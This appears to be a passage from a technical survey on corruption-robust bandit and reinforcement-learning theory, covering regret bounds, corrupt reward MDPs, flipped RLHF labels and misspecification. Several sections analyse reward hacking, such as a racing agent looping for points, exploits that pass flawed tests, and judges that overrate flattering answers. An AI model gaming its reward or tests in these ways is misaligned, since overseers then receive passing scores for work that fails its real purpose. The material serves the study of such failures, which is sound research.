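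### Weighting observations by their uncertainty

Elimination needs a fixed set of actions, but in a contextual problem the available actions change from round to round, as when a website has different articles to recommend to each visitor. The standard algorithm, OFUL, is optimistic, meaning that it chooses the action whose reward could plausibly be highest. It measures the uncertainty of an action x by u(x) = √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x), where the matrix Σ = λI + Σ_i x_i x_iᵀ is built from past actions x_i and λ is a small constant. This uncertainty is large when past actions provide little information about the direction of x, and it shrinks as similar actions accumulate. OFUL plays the action that maximizes ⟨θ̂, x⟩ + β·u(x), where θ̂ is its estimate and β is the radius of its confidence set.

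With correct rewards, β can be about √d. A corruption of size c on an action with uncertainty u can shift θ̂ by as much as |c|·u. Since u may be close to 1 for an unfamiliar action, the obvious remedy is to increase β by the whole budget C. Regret is of order β times the sum of the uncertainties, and that sum can reach √(dT), so the increase adds a regret term proportional to C√T.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, avoid the product by trusting unfamiliar observations less. Each observation enters the regression with weight

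w = min{1, α/u(x)},

and the matrix Σ uses the same weights. A corruption of size c can now move the estimate by at most |c|·w·u ≤ α|c|, whichever action it hits. The whole budget adds at most αC to β. With α = √d/C, that is √d, about as much as the noise already required. For example, with d = 4 and C = 100, α is 0.02. A reward from a completely unfamiliar direction, with u = 1, gets one-fiftieth of the normal weight, and all 100 units of corruption together widen β by 2.

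The drawback is that the learner learns more slowly about unfamiliar actions. In rounds with full weight, the uncertainties sum to about √(dT) as before, and multiplying by β ≈ √d gives d√T. In the other rounds w = α/u, so u = w·u²/α. The sum of w·u² is at most about d for a run of any length, so these uncertainties sum to at most about d/α = √d·C, and multiplying by β adds dC to the regret. The total is d√T + dC, which matches the lower bounds for both terms.

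The method limits the influence of any single reward rather than trying to identify corrupted ones. Its guarantee holds even though the adversary sees the action and its reward before choosing the corruption. But the algorithm is deterministic, so it cannot reach the better rate for weak corruption. When Liu and colleagues wrote, it was still unknown whether any algorithm could reach that rate when the set of actions keeps changing.

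To choose α, the learner must assume a corruption budget B. Its regret is then d√T + dB as long as C is at most B, and otherwise the only guarantee is the trivial one of order T. Assuming B = √T keeps the regret at order d√T and protects the learner against corruption up to that level. He et al. prove that this is the best possible trade-off: if an algorithm's worst regret on correct rewards is R, then corruption of order R/d can make its regret linear. This is less than the budget of order R in the attacks on ordinary bandits. The smaller budget is enough, for example, when there is one good action and d others that are worse by a constant gap. Regret of R on correct rewards allows on the order of R plays of the others in total, so at least one of them is played only about R/d times. If that action were actually the best, an adversary could hide the fact by corrupting only those plays.

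### Reward vectors that change every round

In an adversarial linear bandit, the true reward vector θ_t can change every round, and the learner competes with the best fixed action for the whole sequence. Corruption further changes the rewards the learner observes, without changing the true rewards. It cannot be treated as part of the change in θ_t, because corruption that depends on the drawn action need not be linear in the features.

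Algorithms for this setting usually rely on importance weighting. When the learner plays an action with probability q, it divides the observed reward by q, which makes the estimate correct on average even though most actions go unobserved in any round. This division helps a strong adversary who corrupts only the actions that are rarely sampled. If q = 0.001, each unit of corruption shifts the estimate by 1,000.

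Liu and colleagues kept these weights bounded by sampling from a more concentrated distribution and rejecting draws with high uncertainty. Their regret bound of √(d³T) + dC has the right corruption term but an extra factor of √d in the first term. With 100 features and a million rounds, the first term equals the number of rounds.

*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* removes the extra factor, which reduces the term in this example to 100,000. Its algorithm gives each action a radius that can only grow, and constructs reward estimates so that these radii, rather than 1/q, limit the effect of a corruption. The rule that sets the action probabilities also uses the radii, which creates a negative term that offsets the bias from corruption and the ordinary estimation error. For K actions the regret is √(dT·log K) + dC. Because K appears only inside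 a logarithm, the algorithm can run on a fine grid over a continuous set of actions, which gives d√T + dC in general.

This rate equals the one for a fixed θ*, which settles the statistical question. But the number of grid points is exponential in d, so an efficient algorithm with this rate is still not known. The learner must also know the budget.

### Rewards on a curve

Many rewards cannot be linear because they are probabilities, such as the chance that a user clicks. A generalised linear model passes the linear score through a fixed increasing curve μ, so the mean reward is μ(⟨θ*, x⟩). With the logistic curve, a score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5 and a score of −4 gives about 0.018.

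*A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* proves that the dC term is unavoidable here as well, once T is at least of order dC. The proof is similar to the one for the K·C term in ordinary bandits. It uses d versions of a problem, each with a different best action, which is better than the rest by Δ and which the adversary hides. Averaged over the versions, the learner plays the best action in one round in d, so hiding it takes TΔ/d of corruption, while the regret is close to TΔ. Setting Δ to about dC/T uses the whole corruption budget and gives regret of order dC. With d = 10, C = 50 and T = 10,000, Δ is 0.05, the adversary hides about 1,000 plays, and the regret is about 450.

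The upper bound in the same work extends uncertainty weighting to curved rewards and has a corruption term of d(1 + κ)C, where κ is one over the smallest slope of μ in the relevant range. For logistic scores between −4 and 4, κ is about 57. An example shows that this algorithm does incur the factor of κ. One action succeeds half of the time and another almost never does. The adversary erases the bad action's successes, which takes little corruption because there are so few. This makes the bad action look even worse, but it also pushes the estimate onto the flat part of the curve, where the algorithm treats each observation as carrying little information. Its confidence set then shrinks so slowly that the bad action still counts as promising for about κC rounds. Whether another algorithm can avoid κ is an open question.

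### Sequences of states

In each episode of an episodic MDP, the learner starts in some state and follows a chosen policy for H steps. An adversary can now corrupt either the rewards or the transitions, which are the probabilities of moving between states. A faulty verifier corrupts only rewards, whereas tampering with a robot's surroundings corrupts transitions, because the same movement then leads somewhere else.

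Corrupted transitions are harder to handle than corrupted rewards. If only the rewards vary, regret on the observed rewards can stay at order √T even when an adversary chooses new rewards in each episode. If transitions can also change without limit, sublinear regret is impossible in general. Bounds for corrupted transitions therefore need a corruption budget even when the true and observed rewards are the same.

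*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris et al., 2019) gave the first such bounds. The learner does not need to know the level of corruption, and the adversary chooses the corruption for each episode before seeing the policy for that episode. With finitely many states and actions, the regret is of order (1 + C)·√T + C², omitting the dependence on states, actions and H. C is the number of corrupted episodes, so a tiny change to one reward counts as much as corrupting the whole episode.

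Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, measure the size of the changes instead, with separate totals Cʳ for rewards and Cᵖ for transitions. They also treat the two timings separately. If the adversary commits before seeing the learner's policy, the regret is

√T + Cʳ + Cᵖ + (Cᵖ)² + Cᵖ·Cʳ,

again without the factors for states, actions and H. If it can wait until it has seen the policy, or even each action within the episode, the regret is √T + (Cʳ)² + (Cᵖ)². Later summaries often shorten the first bound to √T + C², which hides a useful special case. When only rewards are corrupt, every squared term disappears and the regret is √T + Cʳ.

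For the weaker adversary, the algorithm treats each policy as an action and adapts BARBAR, the bandit method that never permanently drops an action. There are too many policies to try individually, so it reuses recorded steps to simulate policies it never ran. A corrupted reward changes one number in these simulations, but a corrupted transition sends the simulated policy into the wrong state and can change all the rewards that follow. Each unit of Cᵖ therefore counts H times as much as a unit of Cʳ in the estimation error.

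The squared terms come from restarts. When the simulations repeatedly run out of usable data, the algorithm treats the transitions as corrupt and restarts the epoch. An adversary can distort one epoch without triggering a restart, then force repeated restarts in the next while the learner keeps acting on the distorted estimates.

Random sampling no longer helps against an adversary who sees the policy, so Chen and colleagues return to eliminating policies permanently, with confidence intervals wide enough to tolerate a total corruption of about √(HT). If the corruption is larger, the algorithm may eliminate the best policy. But total regret is at most HT, which is then less than the square of the corruption, so a regret bound with a squared corruption term still holds.

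### An added cost without knowing the budget

In *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021) obtain a regret bound of √T + C for finite MDPs, even when both rewards and transitions are corrupted and C is unknown. This matches a lower bound by Wu and others. With 10,000 episodes and C = 100, and without the omitted factors, the new bound is 200, while the 2019 bound is 20,100 and Chen and colleagues' shortened bound is 10,100, both more than the number of episodes.

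The method runs several copies of an algorithm that does need a budget, each with a different guess of the total corruption. Suppose the smallest guess is 128. The learner uses that copy in at least half of the episodes, the copy with a guess of 256 in a quarter, the copy with a guess of 512 in an eighth, and so on. If the true total is 512, the copy with that guess meets only about 64 units of corruption, because the rest falls in episodes that use other copies. Each copy therefore has to tolerate only about 64 units if its guess is right, and the copies with larger guesses add little regret.

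The learner also compares the copies' average rewards. A copy with a low guess should learn faster if the guess is correct. If it does clearly worse than a copy with a higher guess, its guess must be too low, so the learner discards it and restarts with the next-lowest guess as the smallest.

These results depend on weak timing. The adversary can use everything up to the previous episode but does not see the current policy, and C counts the largest change over all policies. An adversary that saw which copy was in charge could save its whole corruption budget for the cautious ones. No refinement could then restore the bound, because the C² lower bound for bandit algorithms with clean regret of √T also holds for MDPs.

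Wei and colleagues' reduction also works outside MDPs. Liu and colleagues apply it to their weak bound for linear bandits, so the algorithm doesn't need to know the corruption budget. The rate remains d√T + √d·C∞ up to a logarithmic factor.

### When a fixed share of episodes is corrupt

The total C may also grow in proportion to T, for instance if an adversary can corrupt a share ε of all episodes. Every bound above then becomes linear in T, and no algorithm can do better than a loss of order ε per episode.

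An example with two actions proves this. Let ε = 0.1, and let the first action succeed half of the time. In one world, the second action succeeds with probability 0.556, and the adversary changes its reward to 0 in a random tenth of the episodes. In the other, it succeeds with probability 0.444, and the adversary changes its reward to 1 in a random tenth. In both worlds, the learner sees both actions succeed half of the time, so it must behave identically however much data it collects. In at least one world, it therefore picks the wrong action at least half of the time and loses at least 0.028 per episode. For general ε, the loss is at least ε/(4(1 − ε)).

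The adversary here picks its episodes at random, regardless of what the learner does, so the limit also holds under weak corruption. A small ε leaves open the possibility of a nearly optimal policy. For the exploit, however, ε is the share of rounds that the learner spends on it, and training can drive that share towards 1.

### Flipped preference labels

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person or another model judges whether the learner's output is better than an alternative, and the learner receives this judgement instead of a numerical reward. The usual assumption is that the learner's output is preferred with probability μ(R₁ − R₂), where R₁ is the true reward of that output, R₂ is the true reward of the alternative, and μ is a curve such as the logistic. If reward is linear in known features and the alternative is always the same, each comparison resembles one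 round of a generalised linear bandit.

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, let an adversary see each correct label and flip up to C of them. The learner makes one comparison per episode and cannot ask again about the same output, so it has no way to outvote a false label. It knows an upper limit on the number of flips. Its objective is the average return over the worst share α of outcomes, a common measure of risk. With known transitions, the leading terms of the regret are

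κd·√(T/α) + κdC/α,

with κ again one over the smallest slope of the curve. (Ni and Lai use the same letter for the slope itself.)

Setting α = 1 gives the ordinary expected return and a regret of κd(√T + C). For a learner that optimizes only the worst 5% of outcomes (α = 0.05), the noise term is about 4.5 times as large and the corruption term is 20 times as large. The corruption term grows more because the measure gives each outcome in the bad tail a weight of up to 1/α, and an adversary can aim all of its flips at those outcomes, while random noise affects them only as often as they occur.

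The defence again gives a comparison less weight when its features are unfamiliar, and fixes the weight before the label arrives. In experiments with four kinds of attack, this weighting consistently gave lower regret than an unweighted version that also allowed for corruption. The dC lower bound for generalised linear rewards should carry over to the case α = 1, because when rewards are 0 or 1 its adversary only turns successes into failures.

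### Several imperfect judges

In practice, label errors usually come from persistent biases and blind spots in annotators and reward models, rather than from an attacker with a limited number of flips. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner with M such sources, each of which labels every comparison. Each source's probability of preferring the learner's output may differ from an ideal judge's by at most ω in total over the run. Regret here is the loss in the probability that the ideal judge prefers the learner's output to a reference.

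Their algorithm has regret of order √(T/M) + ω, plus further terms if it also has to learn the transitions. The lower bound is the larger of √(T/M) and ω. Adding judges averages out the noise in individual labels, but in the worst case all the judges are wrong in the same direction, so ω does not shrink as M grows. With 10,000 episodes and 25 judges, √(T/M) is 20, so adding judges stops helping much once ω exceeds 20, which corresponds to an average error of 0.002 in each preference probability.

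Shi and colleagues also show that a learner that pools all labels and ignores possible bias has regret of order ω√T on some problems, up to a maximum of T. For ω = 20 in the same example, that is 2,000 instead of 40. The learner's confidence set allows only for noise, so it can exclude the truth, and optimism then leads the learner to keep choosing outputs that the judges overrate. Uncertainty weighting again replaces the product of ω and √T with a sum.

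The bound depends heavily on ω, which must limit the total error for every sequence of policies the learner might choose, including one that repeats the same policy in all T episodes. A judge with a fixed wrong criterion therefore satisfies this limit only if its error averages at most ω/T under every policy. Suppose a judge should prefer a kind of flattering answer 20% of the time but prefers it 90% of the time. A policy that always gives such answers accumulates an error of 0.7 per episode, so over 10,000 episodes ω must be at least 7,000, even if the learner has not yet found such a policy.

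### The rates side by side

The table leaves out constants, logarithms and lower-order terms. For MDPs, it also leaves out the numbers of states, actions and steps. The last column gives the best known lower bound for the same setting.

| Setting | Timing and budget | Regret bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, fixed actions | Weak, unknown | d√T + √d·C∞ | d√T + √d·C∞ |
| Linear, changing actions | Strong, known | d√T + dC | d√T + dC |
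| Linear, changing reward vector | Strong, known | d√T + dC | d√T + dC |
| Generalised linear | Strong, known | d√T + d(1 + κ)C | d√T + dC |
| MDP, rewards and transitions | Weak, unknown | √T + C∞ | √T + C∞ |
| MDP, rewards and transitions | Strong, unknown | √T + C² | C² term, if clean regret is √T |
| Flipped preferences, expected return | Strong, known | κd(√T + C) | dC |
| M imperfect judges, known transitions | Limit ω for every policy sequence | √(T/M) + ω | max{√(T/M), ω} |

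## Reward errors tied to particular actions

A corruption budget suits an adversary with a limited supply of errors, but a loophole in a reward has no such limit. If a set of tests accepts a program that doesn't do the job, it accepts that program every time the learner submits it. The simplest model gives each action a a fixed error

ε(a) = μ̃(a) − μ(a),

where μ(a) is the action's true mean reward and μ̃(a) is its observed mean. Measured in means, the strong corruption total is then

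C = Σ_t |ε(a_t)| = Σ_a |ε(a)|·n(a),

where n(a) counts how often the learner plays a. No adversary acts here, yet C depends on the policy, because the learner collects the error on every visit.

Regret has the same form, Σ_a Δ(a)·n(a). In the bandit with an honest action and an exploit, each play of the exploit adds 0.4 to the regret and 0.7 to the total corruption C, so C is 1.75 times the regret for any algorithm and any run length.

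This makes the earlier bounds circular. For strong corruption, they have the form R ≤ A + b·C, where A is the regret without corruption and b is of order K for ordinary bandits. Substituting C = 1.75·R gives R ≤ A + 1.75·b·R, which holds for every R if b is at least 1. The same substitution gives a useful bound if the errors are small enough compared with the gaps.

### Corrupt reward MDPs

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, defined the corrupt reward MDP to model errors of this kind. It is an MDP with finitely many states, each with a true reward between 0 and 1, plus a corruption function that turns each state's true reward into an observed one. The learner sees only the observed reward, but its regret is calculated from the true reward. The corruption function is fixed, so it does not react to the learner.

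One of their examples is a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to circle in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly while losing every race. In the model, the observed reward on that loop is high and the true reward is 0. Another example is a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower. The corruption function maps every true reward in the shower to 1 and leaves rewards in the other rooms unchanged.

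Everitt and colleagues considered assuming that true and observed rewards never differ by more than some small amount, but rejected this assumption because all of their examples violate it. Their main negative result shows that a theory of corrupt rewards still has to make some assumption.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose rewards lie on an evenly spaced grid from 0 to 1, and the learner cannot rule out any true reward function or any corruption function. Then the worst-case regret of every policy is at least half that of the worst policy.

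The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image. If the original has true reward r(s) in state s and corruption function c_s, the mirror image has true reward 1 − r(s) and corruption function c_s(1 − x), where x is the true reward. The observed reward in the mirror image is c_s(1 − (1 − r(s))) = c_s(r(s)), the same as in the original, so the learner behaves identically in both. The two true rewards add up to 1 at every step, so the learner's total true rewards in the two environments add up to t after t steps.

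Let M and m be the highest and lowest true totals that any policy can earn in the original environment. The highest total in the mirror image is then t − m. If the learner earns G in the original, its regret there is M − G. In the mirror image it earns t − G, so its regret is (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one is (M − m)/2 or more. M − m is the regret of the worst policy in the original, so choosing the environment where this difference is largest proves the theorem.

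In the mirror image, the honest action and the exploit have the same observed means as in the original case, 0.6 and 0.9, but their true means are 0.4 and 0.8, so the "exploit" is the better action. Over 10,000 rounds, a learner that plays the exploit n times has a regret of 0.4n in the original case and 0.4·(10,000 − n) in the mirror image. Its lowest possible worst-case regret is 2,000, which it achieves by playing each action half of the time.

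Everitt and colleagues do not find the theorem surprising, because if any corruption is possible, the observed reward carries no information about the true reward. They use the theorem to argue that anyone who claims a guarantee should specify how the two rewards are related.

A learner can have high regret even when very few states are corrupt. In a second theorem, Everitt and colleagues assume that the learner can move between n states at will and stay in any of them, that at most two states are corrupt, and that at least half of the n states have a true reward of 1/2 or more. They consider an agent that maximises expected observed reward, and a Bayesian agent that knows about the possible corruption and maximises expected true reward given its beliefs. In the worst environment of this class, both agents lose 1 − 1/n of reward per step in the long run, which is 0.99 out of a possible 1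 when there are 100 states.

To see why, suppose the agent has visited every state and settled on one. In some other environment with the same observed rewards, that state's true reward is only 1/n, while the state with the lowest observed reward has a true reward of 1. Only these two states are corrupt. The Bayesian agent cannot tell the environments apart, because it learns about a state's reward only by visiting the state, and it observes the same reward there on every visit. For this agent, the theorem needs a prior that ends up strictly favouring one state, as almost all priors do. The result concerns the worst environment in the class, so a Bayesian agent with accurate beliefs could still do well on average.

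Even if only two of 100 states are corrupt, the total corruption grows by 0.99 per step when the preferred state has an observed reward of 1. The total depends on how often the learner visits the corrupt states, which depends on how attractive the errors make them.

### Comparing each error with its gap

A condition that does work compares each action's error with its gap. Suppose that the best action a* has no error, and that every other action satisfies |ε(a)| ≤ ρ·Δ(a) for some ρ below 1. The observed gap between a* and a is

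μ̃(a*) − μ̃(a) = Δ(a) − ε(a) ≥ (1 − ρ)·Δ(a).

This is positive for every inferior action, so a* also has the highest observed mean. Multiplying by n(a) and summing over the actions gives

true regret ≤ observed regret / (1 − ρ).

A learner with sublinear regret on the observed rewards therefore has sublinear regret on the true rewards too. It needs neither a defence against corruption nor the value of ρ. The total corruption is at most ρ times the true regret, so it also grows sublinearly.

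If an action's error exceeds its gap, the guarantee can fail completely. Suppose a* is the only best action and still has no error, but some action b has ε(b) > Δ(b). Then b has a higher observed mean than a*. A learner with sublinear observed regret therefore plays a* in a vanishing share of rounds, so its true regret grows linearly.

The table shows what an observed regret of 300 over 10,000 rounds implies for three versions of the exploit. The true means are 0.6 and 0.2 in all three.

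| Observed mean of exploit | ρ | Plays of exploit | True regret | Total corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 1,000 | 400 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 3,000 | 1,200 | 900 |
| 0.9 | 1.75 | 9,000 | 3,600 | 6,300 |

In the last row, the honest action's observed mean is 0.3 lower than the exploit's, so an observed regret of 300 corresponds to 1,000 plays of the honest action and 9,000 of the exploit.

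The total corruption in the middle row is 900, nine times √T. An adversary could force linear regret on many algorithms by concentrating that much corruption on the rewards of the best action. A fixed error on a bad action does much less harm because it cannot move to another action.

Only errors that make an inferior action look better matter for the argument. If an inferior action's reward is too low, its observed gap is wider and the learner avoids it sooner. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, say that overstated rewards account for most of the examples in a well-known collection of reward-hacking cases. They also argue that correcting the rewards for a few transitions (moves from one state to the next) may be enough to make a bad reward function produce good behaviour, although finding those transitions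 takes human feedback.

An error on the best action also matters. In general, the condition is ε(a) − ε(a*) ≤ ρ·Δ(a). A constant added to every reward cancels out, but if the best action's reward is understated, a smaller error can make another action look better. If the tests reject half of the honest action's correct programs, its observed mean reward falls from 0.6 to 0.3. An exploit with true mean 0.2 then needs an error of just over 0.1 to look better, instead of just over 0.4.

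ρ determines whether the learner can settle on the wrong action, but not how much reward it then loses. An error of 0.05 on an action with a gap of 0.01 gives ρ = 5, yet playing that action in all 10,000 rounds gives a total regret of only 100. If b is the action with the highest observed mean, then Δ(b) ≤ ε(b) − ε(a*), so the loss per round from playing b is never larger than the difference between the two errors.

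### Whole policies

The same argument applies to sequential problems if policies take the place of actions. A policy's error is the difference between its observed and true returns, and its gap is how far its true return falls below the best policy's. Small errors can add up over many steps, so an error of 0.01 per step becomes 1 over 100 steps. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues list misjudging the cumulative effect of small rewards as a common cause of reward hacking, and give the example of a racing agent that loops through checkpoints to collect points.

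*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with all the numbers needed to calculate ρ. An agent moves around a five-by-five grid in which the goal has a reward of 10 and cells further away have lower rewards. Two corner cells have a true reward of 6 but an observed reward of 11. An agent trained on the observed reward with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, went straight to a corrupt corner. Its average observed return was 73 and its true return was 48. An agent trained on the true reward had observed and true returns of 64. The corner policy therefore had an error of 25 and a gap of 16, so ρ was about 1.56.

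Their method assumes that the true reward changes gradually from cell to cell, and treats cells that break this pattern as corrupt. It ranks cells by how badly they violate the smoothness condition, removes the worst ones until no violations remain, and gives the removed cells the lowest reward that smoothness allows. With this method, the agent reached a true return of 64 while seeing only the corrupt reward, but it took 57,000 episodes, compared with about 31,000 when training on the true reward.

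This assumption avoids the no-free-lunch theorem because it requires corrupt cells to stand out from their neighbours. Smoothness alone would not be enough, since the mirror image of a smooth true reward is also smooth. The assumption rules out the mirror image because almost all of the ordinary cells would be corrupt there without standing out. It also requires a known measure of distance between states. The assumption is plausible for a broken sensor in one location, but much less so for a loophole that affects a whole region of similar behaviour, where the observed reward could also be smooth.

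### Elimination with a correct budget

A high enough corruption budget does not let the learner cope with the exploit. Widened elimination adds C/N to the radius of each confidence interval. If it assumes C = 6,300, the total from the last row of the table, the added radius is still 1.26 after 5,000 plays of each action. The intervals cover the whole range of rewards, so the learner drops neither action, alternates between them for all 10,000 rounds and has a true regret of about 2,000.

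This regret is consistent with the theorem for widened elimination, whose bound of order K·C is about 12,600, too large to guarantee anything. It is also the lowest worst-case regret possible for this pair of worlds, by the no-free-lunch argument. The learner keeps the honest action only because it never acts on what it has observed.

A lower assumed budget makes the result worse. With a budget of 100 and the same confidence level as in the earlier example, the learner discards the honest action after about 1,960 plays of each action. The actual corruption is about 1,370 by then, so the theorem no longer applies. The true regret ends at about 3,200.

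More data does not help, because the corruption grows in proportion to the number of plays. After N plays of the exploit, the total corruption is 0.7N, and a budget large enough to cover it adds at least 0.7 to the radius. The observed means differ by only 0.3, so the intervals always overlap under such a budget.

For small errors, preparing for corruption can be unnecessarily cautious. Suppose there are K − 1 inferior actions, all with gap Δ and error ρΔ. After N plays of each action, the total corruption is (K − 1)·ρΔ·N. Ignoring noise, widened elimination drops the inferior actions while its budget is still valid only if

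(1 − ρ)·Δ > 2·(K − 1)·ρΔ, or ρ < 1/(2K − 1).

Widened elimination requires ρ below 1/3 with two actions and below about 0.05 with ten, while ordinary elimination works for any ρ below 1. The widened version has the stricter limit because it has to allow for all the errors falling on the same action, which cannot happen when each error is tied to its own action.

### Errors that depend on play counts

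Alternating between actions can be more than a fallback if the errors depend on how often the learner plays each action. *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann, 2025) studies a hiring committee that favours candidates similar to its members. Each action is a group to hire from, and everyone hired joins the committee. The true value μ(a) of each group a stays the same, but the observed mean is μ(a)·f(share of a), where f never decreases and the share is the fraction of past plays that went to a, including imaginary plays that represent the committee's initial makeup.

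If f(x) = x and two groups have true means of 0.6 and 0.4, equal shares of the committee give observed means of 0.3 and 0.2, which are in the correct order. Once the worse group has more than 60% of the committee, its observed mean is higher than the better group's. A learner that then favours the worse group increases its share further. Faw and colleagues prove that UCB has linear regret on a simple problem of this kind.

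The total corruption may remain low here because the worse group's observed rewards become almost accurate as its share approaches 1, and the error that keeps the learner away from the better group falls on an action the learner rarely plays. In this respect, the bias is more like an attack on the best action than a loophole.

Dividing each reward by f(share) would remove the bias if the learner knew f, but for a group with a share of 1%, this multiplies the variance by 10,000. Faw and colleagues instead use an elimination algorithm that plays the remaining actions in rotation. Their shares stay almost equal, so the bias scales all their means by about the same factor and preserves their order. The learner doesn't need to know f. Regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, provided that the run is long enough and the initial imbalance is small compared with the logarithm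 of the number of rounds.

The regret bound grows by a factor of 1/f(1/(15K))². With f(x) = x and ten groups, the factor is 22,500. Some extra regret is unavoidable, because the paper's lower bound also grows with K relative to the ordinary lower bound, even for a learner that knows the bias exactly. An exploit's error doesn't change with its share, so rotation cannot remove it.

### Gap-dependent misspecification

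Theorists have also studied errors proportional to the gap in a related problem, where the rewards are correct but the learner's model of them is wrong. In practice, the rewards in a linear bandit are rarely exactly linear in the features. Theorists usually relax the linearity assumption by requiring only that some linear function be within ε of the true mean reward for every action. The best regret bounds are then of order d√T + ε√d·T, ignoring logarithms, so any constant ε leads to linear regret in the worst case.

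Liu, Yin and Wang (2023), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability*, allow larger errors on worse actions instead. They assume that some linear function f satisfies

|f(a) − f₀(a)| ≤ ρ·Δ(a) for every action a,

where f₀(a) is the true mean reward and ρ is below 1. Because the best action has a gap of 0, the model must be exact there. The two functions therefore have the same maximum and the same best action, even if they differ a lot elsewhere. This is a reasonable assumption when a modeller has concentrated on good actions and neglected bad ones.

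The proofs rely on a self-bounding argument, in which the regret limits the error that contributes to it. Liu, Tajdini and colleagues turned this into a general reduction to corruption-robust learning. The observed rewards look like those of a linear bandit with mean f and corruption f₀ − f. The total corruption is at most ρR, where R is the learner's regret under f₀. Regret under f₀ exceeds regret under f by at most this total, so

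R ≤ (regret under f) + ρR, and hence R ≤ (regret under f) / (1 − ρ).

Now run a corruption-robust algorithm whose regret under f is at most A + b·B, as long as the total corruption stays within an assumed budget B. The difficulty is that the budget has to cover ρR, while the bound on R holds only if the budget is large enough. The solution is to choose a B that satisfies both. Ignoring noise, this means

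B = ρ·(A + b·B)/(1 − ρ), or B = ρA/(1 − ρ − ρb).

Suppose the corruption first exceeded B in some round. Through the previous round it was within B, so the regret was at most (A + b·B)/(1 − ρ), and the corruption was at most ρ times that, which is B. If B includes a little slack for one more round, the corruption could not have exceeded it. This argument requires the algorithm's guarantee to hold at every round, not only at the end.

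With A = 1,000, b = 10 and ρ = 0.05, the budget is about 111 and the regret is at most about 2,220. With ρ = 0.1, the denominator is negative and no budget works, because ρ·(1 + b) must be below 1. For linear bandits b is about d, so the reduction allows ρ up to about 1/d and gives regret of order d√T. If the exploit's ρ of 1.75 replaced the model error, no value of b could satisfy the condition.

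### The 1/√d threshold

A specialised algorithm can do better than the reduction. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) first analyses LinUCB, another name for the optimistic algorithm OFUL. It shows that LinUCB keeps regret of order √T without any redesign if ρ is at most of order 1/(d√(log T)). For a trillion rounds and ten features, with features, weights and noise all of order 1, the limit on ρ is about 0.0025. The paper calls the condition mild because 1/√(log T) is still about 0.19 for that many rounds, but the full condition also includes a factor of 1/(8d).

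They then show that phased elimination tolerates ρ up to 1/(16√d), regardless of the number of rounds. Liu, Tajdini and colleagues independently reached the same rate with a constant of 1/64. In each phase, the learner estimates the linear weights from a well-chosen mix of the remaining actions. If the model's error on those actions is at most e, it shifts the estimated reward of any action by at most about 2√d·e. At first e may be large, because some remaining actions have large gaps. But each phase roughly halves the largest remaining gap, and since the error on each action is at most ρ times that action's gap, the limit on the errors halves too. When ρ is a small multiple of 1/√d, the shift stays well below the current largest gap, so the learner never drops the best action. A uniform error ε would not shrink, and would eventually exceed the gaps that the learner still has to distinguish.

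Liu, Yin and Wang had conjectured that a constant ρ, independent of d, might be possible. Liu, Tajdini and colleagues disproved this with 3T actions whose feature vectors are nearly orthogonal. The linear function gives one hidden action a high reward and the others small rewards, because their vectors overlap slightly with that action's. The model error cancels those small rewards, so every other action has a true reward of 0. The learner observes only zeros until it tries the hidden action, and T rounds are too few to search through 3T actions. The ratio of error to gap is the largest overlap between two vectors, about √(8·log(3T)/(d − 1)).

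The two results match in their dependence on d, up to logarithmic factors, but they leave a wide range of ρ uncovered. With 10,000 features and 10,000 rounds, the algorithm's guarantee requires ρ below about 0.00016, while the impossibility result begins at about 0.09.

A similar threshold on the ratio of error to gap applies to uniform errors if all gaps are above some minimum Δ. Zhang, He and colleagues (2023), in *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits*, found that a model error up to about Δ/√d still allows regret of order d²/Δ, and that efficient learning is impossible above that level, again up to logarithms.

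Liu, Tajdini and colleagues also extended the reduction to MDPs, where the condition applies to whole policies. The expected model error along a policy's path, summed over the H steps of an episode, must be at most ρ times the difference between the best policy's return and its own. In linear MDPs, whose transition probabilities are linear in d known features, regret is of order √(d³H²T) for ρ up to about 1/(dH). The condition allows the environment to be far from linear in states that good policies never visit. But with 10 features and 100 steps, ρ must be below about 0.001, and logarithmic factors lower that limit further.

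### A wrong model and wrong observations

In gap-dependent misspecification, the learner observes its true target, f₀(a), plus noise, and only its linear model is wrong, whereas in reward hacking the observations themselves are wrong. For small ρ this distinction hardly matters, because the true and observed rewards have the same best action and a corruption-robust bound already applies to the true reward. Replacing C with ρR in R ≤ A + b·C gives R ≤ A/(1 − ρb) when ρb < 1, with the budget chosen as before.

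The distinction becomes decisive when errors are larger than the gaps between the actions' mean rewards. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2023) gives an example with two actions whose true mean rewards are 20 and 18. The learner's model has one weight θ and predicts rewards of 3θ and θ. For any θ, at least one prediction is off by 8.5 or more, over four times the gap of 2. But fitting the model to any mixture of observations gives a θ between 6.7 and 18. Since 3θ is greater than θ whenever θ is positive, the learner always chooses the better action and has no regret.

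This result generalises to linear bandits with many actions. For any d actions with linearly independent features, the linear model can be fitted exactly to their true mean rewards. If every such fit ranks the best action first, then LinUCB and a simple ε-greedy method both have regret of order √T, however large the model error is.

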